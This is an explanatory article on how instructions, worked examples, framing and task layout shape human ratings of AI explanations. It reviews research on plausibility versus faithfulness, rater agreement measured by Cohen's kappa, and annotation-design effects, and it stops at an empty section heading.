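# How instructions and worked examples shape human ratings of AI explanations

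## What are people judging when they rate an AI explanation?

An explanation of an AI system is an account, meant for people, of why the system produced a particular output. People most often need explanations for language models, which are programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to write and answer questions. A language model produces each answer through a long series of arithmetic operations that nobody can read as reasons. Researchers have devised several ways to turn these operations into something readable, and they often compare the results by asking people to rate them.

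How people rate an AI explanation depends on the explanation and on what the researchers told them. Someone asked whether a text "makes sense" may well rate it higher than someone asked to check every step against the evidence. This matters because researchers cite human ratings when they claim that a model is interpretable, and companies train models on records of human preferences.

### Four kinds of explanation

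*On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2022) gives a fact-checking example in which a model must decide whether two sentences support the claim that "No Way Out" came out in 1997. One sentence introduces "No Way Out" as the debut album of the rapper Puff Daddy, and the other gives its release date as July 1, 1997. The model answers that they support the claim.

The simplest explanation of that answer highlights the words that mattered most, which might be "No Way Out" and "1997". Methods of this kind score every word by importance, as Sun (2026) describes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. One way to score a word is to delete it and measure how much the model's output changes.

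A written reason states the connection in sentences: "It" in the second sentence refers to the album, and the date is the release date, so the album came out in 1997. Raters see the same kind of text whether a system produces the answer first and the reason afterwards, writes the reason first and derives the answer from it, or learns to produce the two together.

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. Here, a trace might read, "The claim is about a year. The second sentence contains a date. 'It' must mean the album. The year matches, so the claim holds." Researchers introduced these traces mainly to get better answers, as Sun points out, and only later began to treat them as explanations.

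Feature descriptions are about the model's internals rather than any single answer. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity, roughly a pattern across many internal numbers that is strong for some texts and weak for others. If a pattern is strong whenever the text contains "July 1", "1997" or "last spring", a researcher might describe it as "calendar dates", and a rater would then judge how well that label fits a sample of the texts.

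### Plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness

People can want different things from an explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can also be useful, meaning that it helps someone do something, such as catch the model's mistakes.

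Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical case in which an explanation can be useful and plausible without being faithful. A system highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and doubt the rest, so their decisions improve. The highlights are useful, and they are plausible whenever the model is right, but they are unfaithful because neither the words nor the punctuation had anything to do with how the model decided. A full printout of the model's arithmetic would be perfectly faithful but would not help an ordinary reader.

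Plausibility is the only one of the three properties that a rater can judge from the text alone. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to check an explanation against it would not need the explanation. Even a false step in the middle of a reasoning trace doesn't show that the trace is unfaithful, because it may accurately report a mistake the model made. If so, a rater who marks the trace down for the error is penalising it for being faithful.

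Testing faithfulness means intervening on the model. With highlights, researchers remove the marked words and see whether the model's confidence drops, or keep only those words and see whether the answer stays the same. With written reasons, they can insert a word that changes the answer and check whether the new reason mentions it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) also favors systematic intervention over subjective assessment. Sun notes that deleting words can produce unnatural inputs, and that improving a model on one faithfulness test does not reliably improve it on others. Despite these weaknesses, the tests examine the model itself, which a rater cannot do by reading text.

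To test whether an explanation is useful, researchers need a task with a measurable outcome. Asking people whether an explanation would help them records only their impression. In *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe an older experiment on computer menus in which participants preferred a two-level design, although they worked faster and made fewer errors with a single level.

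Current rating questions do not always respect these boundaries. In a study reported in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), raters scored explanations from 1 to 5 on two dimensions. For "coherence", they assessed whether an explanation was sensible and clear and whether it "effectively captures the rationale". That phrase could mean the reasoning that justifies the answer or the reasoning that the model used, and a reader can assess only the first. A rater who finds an explanation clear but doubts that it captures the rationale must record both opinions in one score. The problem extends beyond this study. According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), most evaluations of the explanations that language models give for their own answers concentrate on plausibility.

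Even plausibility is hard to measure without instructions influencing the result. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes two common ways to measure it: ask people directly, or count how far the model's highlights match highlights made by people. The second also depends on instructions, though it looks more objective, because the people making the highlights were told what to mark. Tan compares the instructions behind two datasets of reviews. For one, researchers asked for the most important words that would tell someone to see a film; for the other, they asked for *all* the words that reflected the sentiment. A method that marks three words could match the first set of highlights well and the second badly.

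### The parts of a rating task

A researcher who sets up a rating study has to settle at least six things:

- the instruction, the text that tells raters what to judge and how, sometimes with a rubric that describes what earns each score;
- the exemplars, worked examples with the answer or score that the researcher considers right;
- the framing, which covers what raters learn about an explanation's source, purpose or correctness, apart from the scoring criteria;
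- the response scale, for example a yes-or-no choice or five points from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", together with its layout on the screen;
- the items, meaning which explanations appear and in what order;
- the raters, with their knowledge, language and motives.

Social scientists treat all such choices as part of the measuring instrument. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply that view to AI evaluation. They count the guidelines for raters among the "measurement instruments", alongside scoring rules and the formulas that combine scores, so on this view changing the guidelines changes the instrument.

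The layout of a rating task can by itself change the ratings. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task in which they labelled tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. All five groups read a tutorial with definitions and examples and worked on the same 3,000 tweets. When the questions about hate speech and offensive language appeared on one screen, 26.8% of the labels were "hate speech". The figure was 33.5% when raters judged all their tweets for hate speech before judging any for offensive language. The finding is relevant to any task in which people apply a loosely defined term to a series of texts, though the study tested only tweets, not explanations.

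### From question to score

Survey researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. Beck (2025) argues in *Improving Annotation Quality* that labelling data closely resembles filling in a web survey, since in both a person sees some material and picks from a fixed set of answers. The standard account of how people arrive at an answer comes from Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues in *Background Papers*, a collection written for a project on cognitive science and survey methods. A respondent has to understand the question, recall what is relevant, form a judgment and select a response. Someone asked whether they saw a doctor in the past two weeks can misread the period, forget the visit, misjudge its date or decide not to report it.

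Instructions first affect how raters understand the question. In the fuller version of the model summarised in Effortmark's *Book review*, this stage includes attending to instructions and linking key terms to relevant concepts. A rater may interpret "convincing" or "coherent" differently from the researcher. Elangovan and colleagues borrow an example from research on crowd work, in which the question "Is there a dog in this image?" seems clear until a worker sees a toy dog or a wolf. Framing can also affect understanding. Tourangeau and colleagues reproduce a passage about arranging items into groups that readers find nearly impossible to follow until they learn that it is about doing laundry. A rater who knows that a reasoning trace comes from a medical model may likewise read it as a different kind of text.

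At the recall stage, raters draw on what they know about the subject and on other explanations they have seen. A worked example they read two minutes ago is easy to recall and can become an anchor, a starting point from which later judgments move too little. Raters also compare explanations with the ones they have just rated, so a mediocre one may look good after several poor ones.

When raters weigh all this up, qualities they weren't asked about can affect their judgment. Elangovan and colleagues review psychological evidence that people are more inclined to believe a statement when it is easy to process. They connect this with the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences how people assess separate attributes. Raters may therefore give a written reason a high mark for accuracy because it reads smoothly. A rubric that requires them to check particular facts can help prevent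 this, provided that they follow it.

Finally, raters must turn an opinion into one of the available answers. If two people have the same view of an explanation, one may choose 3 and the other 4 because they use the scale differently. A scored example shows them what the researcher means by a 4. Social motives also affect answers. Tourangeau and colleagues note that respondents leave things out to avoid embarrassment and make things up to avoid disappointing the interviewer.

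The model is a simplification. Its proponents observed that respondents sometimes choose an answer before the interviewer has finished the question. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, later acknowledged that it neglects motivational and social sources of error. Other accounts address some of these sources, including "satisficing", in which people settle for the first answer that seems good enough, so a tired rater may skip most of the model's stages.

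A change in the final score does not show at which stage of the rating process it arose. If a worked example raises the average rating, raters may have adopted a new idea of what makes an explanation good, in which case the study now measures something different. Or they may have kept their old idea and learned to use the upper end of the scale, so that the same opinions produce higher ratings.

### Reliability, validity and Cohen's kappa

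How far we can trust a set of ratings depends on its reliability and validity. Reliability is the extent to which repeated measurements of the same thing give the same result. Validity is the extent to which the ratings measure what the researcher says they measure.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain measurement error using a person's height. Each ruler reading equals the true height plus an error. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height. If the ruler starts two centimetres too late, every reading is off by the same amount, so the readings are reliable but inaccurate, and averaging more of them doesn't remove the error. Ratings of explanations are harder to check than heights because there is no independently known "true coherence" to compare them with.

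People often disagree with their own earlier ratings. Elangovan and colleagues cite work on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed their rating when they scored the same item again after a short interval. Opinions near the middle of the scale were less stable than strong ones.

For reliability between people, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two raters for chance. Suppose that two raters each judge whether 100 explanations are convincing:

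| | Rater B: convincing | Rater B: not convincing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: convincing | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Rater A: not convincing | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 30 = 70 explanations, so the observed agreement P is 0.70. Some of that would occur even if they answered independently. Rater A says "convincing" 60% of the time and rater B 50%, so by chance both would say it in 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 of cases. Both would say "not convincing" in 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 of cases. Chance agreement C is therefore 0.50, and

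κ = (P − C) / (1 − C) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

The raters achieved 40% of the possible agreement beyond chance, which is a kappa of 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less.

A high kappa does not establish validity, because two raters who both mistake fluency for accuracy will still agree. Wallach and colleagues list several kinds of evidence that bear on validity. One is discriminant validity, which means that scores for one concept do not track scores for a different concept too closely. If ratings of "accuracy" rise and fall exactly with ratings of "readability", both ratings probably measure readability.

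### Equal shifts and interactions

An instruction effect is the change in ratings when only the instruction changes. Whether it threatens a comparison between explanation methods depends on how evenly it falls. The figures below are invented average ratings on a five-point scale:

| | Old instruction | New instruction, equal shift | New instruction, interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
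| Written reasons | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.3 |

In the middle column, the new instruction raises both methods' ratings by 0.5, so written reasons still lead by 0.3. In the last column, highlights gain 0.4 and written reasons lose 0.2, which puts highlights ahead. Statisticians call the pattern in the last column an interaction, meaning that the instruction's effect differs between methods.

Any method's average score under the new instruction can be written as q + s + t, where q is its score under the old instruction, s is the part of the change that all methods share, and t is the part specific to that method. Subtracting method B's score from method A's cancels s and leaves (q of A − q of B) + (t of A − t of B), so a shared change of any size cannot alter the ranking. The ranking reverses only if the difference in t favours the method that originally scored lower and is larger than the original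 gap. In the example, the original gap was 0.3 in favour of written reasons and the difference in t was 0.6 in favour of highlights, so the ranking reversed.

In the height example, the badly placed ruler adds the same error to everyone's measurement, so their order stays the same. Self-reported heights on dating sites, however, distort comparisons between men and women. In a study that Jacobs and Wallach describe, both groups overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more.

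An instruction that only encourages raters to be generous should raise scores for all explanation methods by about the same amount. One that changes the criterion is more likely to affect some methods more than others, because the methods have different strengths. Asking raters to reward readable prose favours written reasons over highlights, while asking them to penalise every unsupported statement gives them grounds to mark down written reasons but not a few highlighted words. This prediction is based on how the methods look, and only an experiment that crosses instructions with methods can confirm it. Kern and colleagues' raters labelled tweets and compared no explanation methods, so their study doesn't test it. The most common hate-speech label for a tweet often differed between versions of their task, but each version had only three raters per tweet, so part of that difference is noise.

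Even if a change in instructions shifts every method's ratings by the same amount, scores from two studies with different instructions can't be compared, and the shift can push a method past a threshold such as "rated above 4". On a scale that stops at 5, a method that averages 4.8 can't rise by half a point, so an instruction that raises ratings can narrow the gap between good methods.

### One standard or many opinions

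Whether an instruction *should* change people's ratings depends on what the researcher wants to learn. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two aims in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In the prescriptive paradigm, the researcher wants every rater to apply one written standard, as a social media company does when it trains moderators in its content policy. In the descriptive paradigm, the researcher wants to record what the raters themselves think.

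They tested the contrast by randomly dividing 60 people into three groups of 20, all of whom labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group was asked, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. A control group was given the prescriptive question and a short definition, but no further guidance. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.20 in the descriptive group, 0.78 in the prescriptive group and 0.15 in the control group. Raw percentages would have overstated agreement in the descriptive group, whose members agreed 73.9% of the time.

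The control group had an official-sounding question and a definition, but its members agreed with one another no more than people who were giving their personal opinions. Raters applied a common standard only when they had the full guidelines. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that even the full guidelines leave gaps, which raters fill with their own judgment.

How to interpret disagreement between raters depends on the study's aim. In a prescriptive study, where the researcher wants raters to apply one standard, disagreement signals a fault in the guidelines or in how raters applied them. In a descriptive study, where the researcher wants raters' own opinions, disagreement is a finding, although it may be hard to tell a real difference of view from a careless click. The aim also affects how to interpret the effect of instructions. Prescriptive guidelines are meant to pull raters towards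 the written standard, which leaves open whether the standard is a good one. In a descriptive study, the same pull would distort the opinions the researcher is trying to measure.

Röttger and colleagues complain that most dataset builders choose neither aim, so their labels reflect neither a single standard nor an interpretable spread of opinion. A five-point question about whether an explanation is "trustworthy" runs the same risk if it gives no criteria for trust. If raters of explanations behave like the control group, each will use their own definition, and the average rating will reflect who happened to take part at least as much as the explanations themselves.

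## How much does the wording of the instruction change the result?

What people highlight depends on what they are told to mark, so the instruction can change the standard researchers use to judge an explanation method. Chiang and Lee (2022) measured the size of this effect in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* by giving raters several instructions for the same texts.

### Seven ways to ask for the important words

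Chiang and Lee chose 100 items from each of two datasets. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. CoS-E contains common-sense questions with five possible answers. One question asks what you are probably experiencing if you fall asleep at school, and the correct answer is boredom. Raters recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, saw each text with its correct answer and marked every word as important or unimportant for that answer. Three raters marked each item under each instruction.

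Four of the seven instructions were deliberately vague. They asked raters to mark either the "words" or the "parts" of the text that either "support" the answer or are "critical for predicting" it. A fifth told raters to mark a word if removing it would lower their confidence in the answer. The last two reused the "parts that support" wording and added four worked examples. In one, only the few words a reader would need to work out the answer were marked in the examples, while in the other, long, unbroken phrases were marked.

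The removal instruction and the long exemplars clearly affected how much people highlighted. In SST-2, raters marked 21% of the words under the removal instruction and 45% after seeing the long exemplars. With the same wording as in the long-exemplar condition but no exemplars, they marked 32%. They marked 36% after seeing the short exemplars, which should have reduced highlighting. The removal instruction also discouraged people from marking words such as "the" and "is", which made up 10% of their highlights, compared with 28% after the long exemplars.

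Smaller changes had no consistent effect. Replacing "word" with "part" in SST-2 lowered the share of highlighted words from 36% to 32% when the instruction said "support", but raised it from 29% to 38% when it said "critical for predicting". Chiang and Lee suspect that raters thought "word" and "part" meant much the same thing, because nobody had explained the difference to them.

Raters of the film reviews agreed most under the removal instruction. Agreement was much lower under the other six, and exemplars did not improve it. This fits what Röttger and colleagues found with hate speech, where a short definition did little to raise agreement but detailed guidelines raised it a lot. In CoS-E, most of these differences disappeared, and agreement was generally higher. Chiang and Lee suggest this is because the questions are shorter, so raters are more likely to focus on the same words, and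 because people share common sense more than they share opinions about films. A precise instruction may therefore help most where the material leaves plenty of room for disagreement.

### How one method overtook another

Chiang and Lee then used the human highlights to compare five explanation methods. They applied the methods to versions of BERT, an early language model, that they had trained on each dataset. The two methods that matter most here are Gradient and Integrated Gradient. Gradient scores a word by how strongly the model's output responds to a tiny change in the numbers that represent the word. Integrated Gradient adds up such responses along a path from a blank input to the actual word.

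Both methods give every word a score, whereas the raters only marked words as important or not. To make them comparable, Chiang and Lee took the average number of words that the three raters had marked in an item, rounded it down to a whole number k, and treated the method's k highest-scoring words as its highlights. They calculated Cohen's kappa between these highlights and each rater's, kept the highest of the three kappas, and averaged the result over the 100 items. The SST-2 results for the two methods were as follows:

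| Instruction | Share of words marked by raters | Gradient | Integrated Gradient | Integrated Gradient minus Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that support | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.39 | −0.03 |
| Words critical for predicting | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Parts that support | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.42 | +0.03 |
| Parts critical for predicting | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.35 | −0.07 |
| Words whose removal lowers confidence | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.47 | +0.05 |
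| Parts that support, with short exemplars | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.37 | −0.05 |
| Parts that support, with long exemplars | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.34 | −0.07 |

Under the removal instruction, Integrated Gradient scores higher than Gradient, 0.47 to 0.42. With the long exemplars, it scores lower, 0.34 to 0.41. Integrated Gradient's score falls by 0.13, while Gradient's falls by only 0.01. The ranking can change because the instruction affects the two methods differently, which is called an interaction.

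Those two conditions differ in both wording and exemplars. To isolate the effect of the exemplars, we have to compare the last row with "parts that support", which has the same wording. Integrated Gradient leads Gradient by 0.03 without exemplars but trails it by 0.07 with the long ones. It also trails by 0.05 with the short ones. Chiang and Lee designed the two sets of exemplars to pull raters in opposite directions, but raters favoured Gradient with both.

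### Does the reversal hold up?

The scoring procedure may explain the reversal. The number of top-ranked words scored for each method (k) depends on how many words raters highlight, which in turn depends on the instruction. For a 20-word review, a method is typically judged on its top four words under the removal instruction and on its top nine with the long exemplars. Across the seven conditions, Integrated Gradient's score falls as raters mark a larger share of the words (correlation −0.94), while Gradient's score hardly changes.

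Integrated Gradient may be good at finding the few most important words and worse at choosing the next five. If so, the raters needn't have changed their minds about which words matter most. Chiang and Lee suggest that the words people marked under the removal instruction tended to be a subset of those marked under the others. Scoring both methods at several fixed lengths would show whether the instruction changed which words people considered important or mainly how many they marked.

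Keeping the best of three kappas complicates comparisons between instructions. Suppose a method's agreement with three raters is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 under one instruction, and 0.3 with each rater under another. The average is 0.3 both times, but the method scores 0.5 under the first instruction and 0.3 under the second. Disagreement among raters can therefore inflate a method's score. This probably doesn't explain Integrated Gradients' high score under the removal instruction, since raters agreed most under that instruction.

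Chance is a more serious worry, because each score rests on 100 short texts and three raters per text, and Chiang and Lee report no confidence intervals. Among the four vague instructions, changing "parts that support" to "parts critical for predicting" turned Integrated Gradient's lead of 0.03 into a deficit of 0.07, exactly the same change that adding the long exemplars produced. Either near-synonyms can change which method scores higher, or differences of this size often arise by chance. Chiang and Lee also do not describe assigning raters to instructions at random, so some of the variation may come from differences between the raters who saw each version.

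The reversal did not recur in CoS-E. Gradient beat Integrated Gradient by at least 0.25 under all seven instructions, and Integrated Gradient did not do better when people marked fewer words. Chiang and Lee point out that their model was only 48.5% accurate on this dataset, so the methods may have had little sensible behaviour to explain.

Even in SST-2, changing the instruction reordered only methods with similar scores. Two other methods, Occlusion and LIME, never scored above 0.34, while Gradient never scored below 0.39. Occlusion scores each word by hiding it from the model, which is nearly what people had to imagine under the removal instruction. Yet it scored only 0.34 under that instruction, the same as under "parts that support".

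The raters were also unusually careful. For the main experiment, Chiang and Lee hand-picked people who had done well on ten trial tasks. In a preliminary trial with ordinary recruits, whose past employers had approved more than 80% of their work, about 17% of the CoS-E submissions had no words marked, even though Chiang and Lee had warned in the instructions that they would reject these. A study with less attentive raters might find a smaller instruction effect, because some of them wouldn't read the instructions.

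The effect on the amount of highlighting is better supported than the reversal, because the removal instruction produced the shortest highlights in both datasets. The reversal shows that an instruction can change which of two closely matched methods looks better, but it is a single result from a small sample.

### Effects of layout and task design

Larger experiments on other labelling tasks show that seemingly minor choices can shift results well beyond chance. Kern and colleagues' tweet experiment varied only the arrangement of the questions across its five groups. The hate-speech labels changed, and the share of "offensive language" labels ranged from 51.6%, when both questions appeared on one screen, to 59.0%, when raters judged all their tweets for offensive language before turning to hate speech.

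Kern and colleagues then trained a separate set of BERT models on each group's labels and tested them all on the five groups' combined labels. For offensive language, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to tweets with and without the label, ranged from 0.772 for the one-screen version to 0.802 for the best. For hate speech, it ranged from 0.681 to 0.704. No version was clearly best overall, and the one that produced the most accurate models for offensive language produced the least accurate ones for hate speech.

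The models' predictions differed more than these modest differences in accuracy suggest. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, models trained on the four versions with separate screens agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90 about which tweets were offensive. Their agreement with models trained on the one-screen version was only 0.68 to 0.75. Kern and colleagues could not tell why that version stood out. Raters may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing both categories together may have made them distinguish the two more sharply.

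Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, later calculated how this variation affects estimates of how common offensive tweets are. Across the five versions, the estimated share of tweets had a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech. The variance was 13 to 15 times what sampling 3,000 tweets would produce alone. A margin of error based only on the number of tweets would therefore be nearly four times too narrow, and labelling more tweets with the same screen would not reveal the problem.

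They also gave the same tweets to seven language models under 12 task designs, keeping the definitions constant. The models' estimates varied more between designs than people's did, and sometimes moved in the opposite direction. Asking about both categories together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 percentage points but raised the models' share by 2.7. Researchers who replace human raters with a language model therefore can't assume that a design will affect both in the same way. Reiter and colleagues suggest that comparisons between groups may be safer than absolute figures, provided that the design affects each group equally. Likewise, a design that affects every explanation method equally won't change their ranking.

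*Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues, 2023) shows what can happen when this condition fails. The study compared two ways of labelling how neighbouring sentences relate, using 1,200 pairs. One pair says that senators assassinated Caesar and that a new series of civil wars broke out. Readers may take the second event as a result of the first or simply as a further event. In one design, raters inserted a linking phrase such as "consequently" or "in addition". In the other, they turned one sentence into a question that the other sentence answered, such as "What is the result of Caesar being assassinated?" Ten raters labelled each pair in each design, and the researchers converted both kinds of answer into the same set of labels.

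The two designs produced at least one label in common for about 88% of the pairs, but the full sets of labels matched for only 6%. Each design also favoured certain relations. In the roughly half of pairs that were compared with reference labels, the linking-phrase design wrongly added "result" 187 times and "contrast" 39 times, while the question design wrongly added them 110 and 84 times. The differences arise partly because "despite this" fits between many pairs of sentences, so raters chose it often, and some rarer relations have no natural linking phrase.

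These differences affected models trained on the labels, in one case more than a change of subject matter did. Pyatkin and colleagues trained models mainly on labels from the linking-phrase design, using speeches from the European Parliament, novels and encyclopedia articles. A model trained on all three kinds of text matched the raters' most common label for 47% of the parliamentary examples. Leaving the parliamentary speeches out of the training data lowered this to 41%, while testing the original model on labels from the question design lowered it to 29%.

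Some of that difference may be due to the raters. The linking-phrase labels came from a pool of 199 people and the question labels from a separate pool of 43, and each pool passed its own qualifying test. Even so, Pyatkin and colleagues found clear links between particular errors and particular features of the designs. Combining both sets of labels also gave the best results on two of three outside test sets, which suggests that each design captured something the other missed.

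Like the tweet experiment, this study did not compare explanation methods, but it shows that a design can favour some answers over others. An instruction would have to do the same to change a ranking. Pyatkin and colleagues also mention earlier research by Jakobsen and others in which how much social groups differed depended on the guidelines for labelling arguments. Changing both the guidelines and the mix of raters could therefore have an effect that neither change would have alone.

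### Rules, standards and personal experience

The experiments on layout and task design left open whether clearer instructions make people more accurate. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested this with 307 people who labelled images. They used the legal distinction between rules, such as "do not drive faster than 55 miles per hour", and standards, such as "do not drive at excessive speed", which drivers have to interpret. They randomly assigned people to receive complete rules, incomplete rules or standards, and offered some of them a bonus for accuracy.

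People with rules were 14% more accurate than people with standards, whereas the bonus raised accuracy by only 3%. The rules took longer to apply. The group with both rules and a bonus was the most accurate and the slowest, spending 32% more time on each image than the group with standards and no bonus. Laux and colleagues could measure accuracy because their images had correct labels. Explanations seldom have correct ratings to compare against, so a researcher who gives raters a detailed rule can usually show only that they agree more, and has to argue separately that the rule is good.

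An instruction can also encourage raters to draw on their differences. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 raters completed an extra step meant to make them draw on their own experience, and 44 did not. The extra step raised the average harm rating from 2.78 to 3.12. It also increased the spread of labels for each item from 1.88 to 2.05 bits (a measure that is zero when everyone gives the same label). Whether that extra spread is a problem depends on whether the study is prescriptive or descriptive.

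*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a much smaller experiment that changed the wording of the material being rated. Fifteen people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts from 1 to 100. The prompts in each pair had the same meaning but different wording. The mean scores of the two prompts in a pair differed by an average of 17.7 points, although only one of the two differences was statistically significant. This suggests that wording might strongly affect ratings, but the experiment didn't test the effect of rewording the instruction.

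### Suspected effects of question wording

Leading questions probably affect ratings of explanations, though the evidence comes from survey research on other topics. Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Kern and colleagues note that questions about opinions are more sensitive to such changes than questions about facts, and whether an explanation is convincing is largely a matter of opinion.

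Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020), in *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?*, apply the idea to computer-generated text. They imagine a researcher who asks, "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?" The question presupposes that A is better. A neutral version would ask how the two sentences compare in fluency. If A always comes from the researcher's own system, the first wording would favour that system. They did not measure how much the change in wording would affect scores.

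Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024), in *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*, catalogued a wider range of possible faults. They collected 227 sets of guidelines from papers published at three major conferences between 2020 and 2022. Trained students checked each set for seven kinds of fault, with an eighth category for anything else:

- ethical problems, such as a disregard for privacy;
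- wording that favours certain results;
- an ambiguous description of the task;
- unclear criteria or undefined points on a scale;
- no advice on unusual cases;
- an assumption that raters have specialist knowledge;
- needlessly complicated or rigid rules.

The students found at least one fault in 77% of the guidelines. Ambiguous descriptions and unclear criteria were the most common faults. In one set of guidelines, raters had to choose the better of two image captions, where "better" was a subjective judgment about whether a caption was descriptive, figurative or both. A rater who prefers plain description and one who enjoys metaphor could both follow these guidelines and choose different captions.

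Ruan and colleagues did not test whether repairing the guidelines changed the ratings, so their 77% figure does not show that three-quarters of the studies had wrong results. They also count vagueness as a fault, which it need not be in a descriptive study. Experiments by Röttger and colleagues and by Chiang and Lee show that vague criteria can reduce agreement. It is reasonable to suspect that several other faults on the list, such as assuming specialist knowledge, affect scores, but this has not been shown.

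### Missing instructions

Readers can look for these problems only if researchers publish what they asked, and they rarely do. Schoch and colleagues sampled 81 papers on text generation from 2019 and 2020. Only eight of the 51 that used human evaluation gave the wording of the questions. Ruan and colleagues found that 202 of 677 papers with human evaluations, about 30%, had released their guidelines. The first figure is for question wording and the second is for guidelines, so they don't establish that reporting improved.

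The name of a rated quality is a poor substitute for the question raters were asked. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (2020), a review of 165 papers on text generation, lists more than 200 terms for such qualities. Schoch and colleagues point out that two studies may use different names for the same quality or the same name for different ones. Two "fluency" scores may therefore not be comparable.

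Collections of human highlights have the same problem. Chiang and Lee examined the seven datasets in ERASER, a widely used benchmark for testing explanation methods against human highlights. For three datasets they found details of the raters but no detailed instructions, and for the other four they found instructions but little or nothing about how the researchers had selected the raters. One of the three without detailed instructions contains film reviews and closely resembles SST-2, where Integrated Gradient and Gradient swapped ranks. Anyone who compares the two methods on the film-review dataset can count the words people marked but can't tell whether the instruction asked them to mark as few as possible.

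## What do worked examples do to raters?

Suppose raters score written reasons from 1 to 5 for completeness. Their instructions include a worked example, a reason from the fact-checking task about "No Way Out": "'It' refers to the album, and the date is the release date, so the album came out in 1997." The researcher gave it a 4.

This example can clarify the criterion for raters, since a complete reason apparently has to explain what "It" refers to. Raters also see how good a reason must be to earn a 4, which shows them how strictly to score. They may also conclude that good reasons are one sentence long and contain the word "so", which gives them a pattern to copy. The researcher probably meant to teach the criterion and how strictly to apply it, and never thought about the word "so".

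These three effects are easy to confuse because they can all change ratings in the same direction. For instance, Chiang and Lee's examples with long highlighted phrases may have made people mark more words through any of the three effects. Other experiments come closer to isolating each effect, but nearly all used material other than explanations.

### Copying the pattern

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for copying in 14 datasets used to test language models. Crowd workers had written the test items, most of them questions, after reading instructions with about eight examples on average. For each dataset, the researchers searched the examples by hand for recurring phrases, merged similar ones and called the most frequent the dominant pattern. On average, this pattern appeared in 73% of the examples and 61% of the items that workers wrote.

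One group of questions tests common sense about how long events last. The instructions gave three examples, all beginning with "how long", and 88% of the workers' questions followed the same pattern. In another dataset, Quoref, variants of "What is the name" accounted for 36% of the examples in the instructions but nearly 60% of the workers' questions.

These figures don't prove that workers copied. "How long" is the natural way to ask about duration, and researchers who want a certain kind of question will choose examples of that kind. Parmar and colleagues reply that datasets for similar tasks have different dominant patterns, each matching its own instructions. They also ran a small experiment in which ten graduate students wrote questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples in the instructions:

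| | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Duration task: share of "how long" questions | 68% | 38% |
| Duration task: number of different patterns | 4 | 10 |
| Quoref task: share of "What is the name" questions | 32% | 8% |
| Quoref task: number of different patterns | 5 | 9 |

The examples made the questions more alike in both tasks. Students who saw no examples still began 38% of their duration questions with "how long" (last column), so some of the pattern arises without copying. The 61% average across the 14 datasets therefore overstates the influence of the examples, but ten students are too few to estimate by how much.

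A test set full of copied questions can make a model look better than it is. When Parmar and colleagues trained a small language model on all the Quoref training questions, it scored 86.7 out of 100 on test questions with the dominant pattern and 73.1 on the rest.

The people in this study wrote items but did not rate them. Raters can't copy a phrase into a score, but they might give higher scores to explanations that resemble the exemplar, which the study did not test. The finding applies more directly when people write the reasons that researchers later use as a standard. If the exemplars lead people to write single short sentences, a system that does the same will match the human reasons well, whatever the content of its sentences.

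One precaution is to show writers the task without a finished explanation. In *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), a study of explanation quality, seven annotators read a guide whose examples contained only a question, the possible answers and the correct answer. They then wrote their own explanations for the examples, and two of the researchers checked these explanations for format and length. The annotators therefore had some guidance on form but no sample explanation to imitate.

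### Setting the level of the scale

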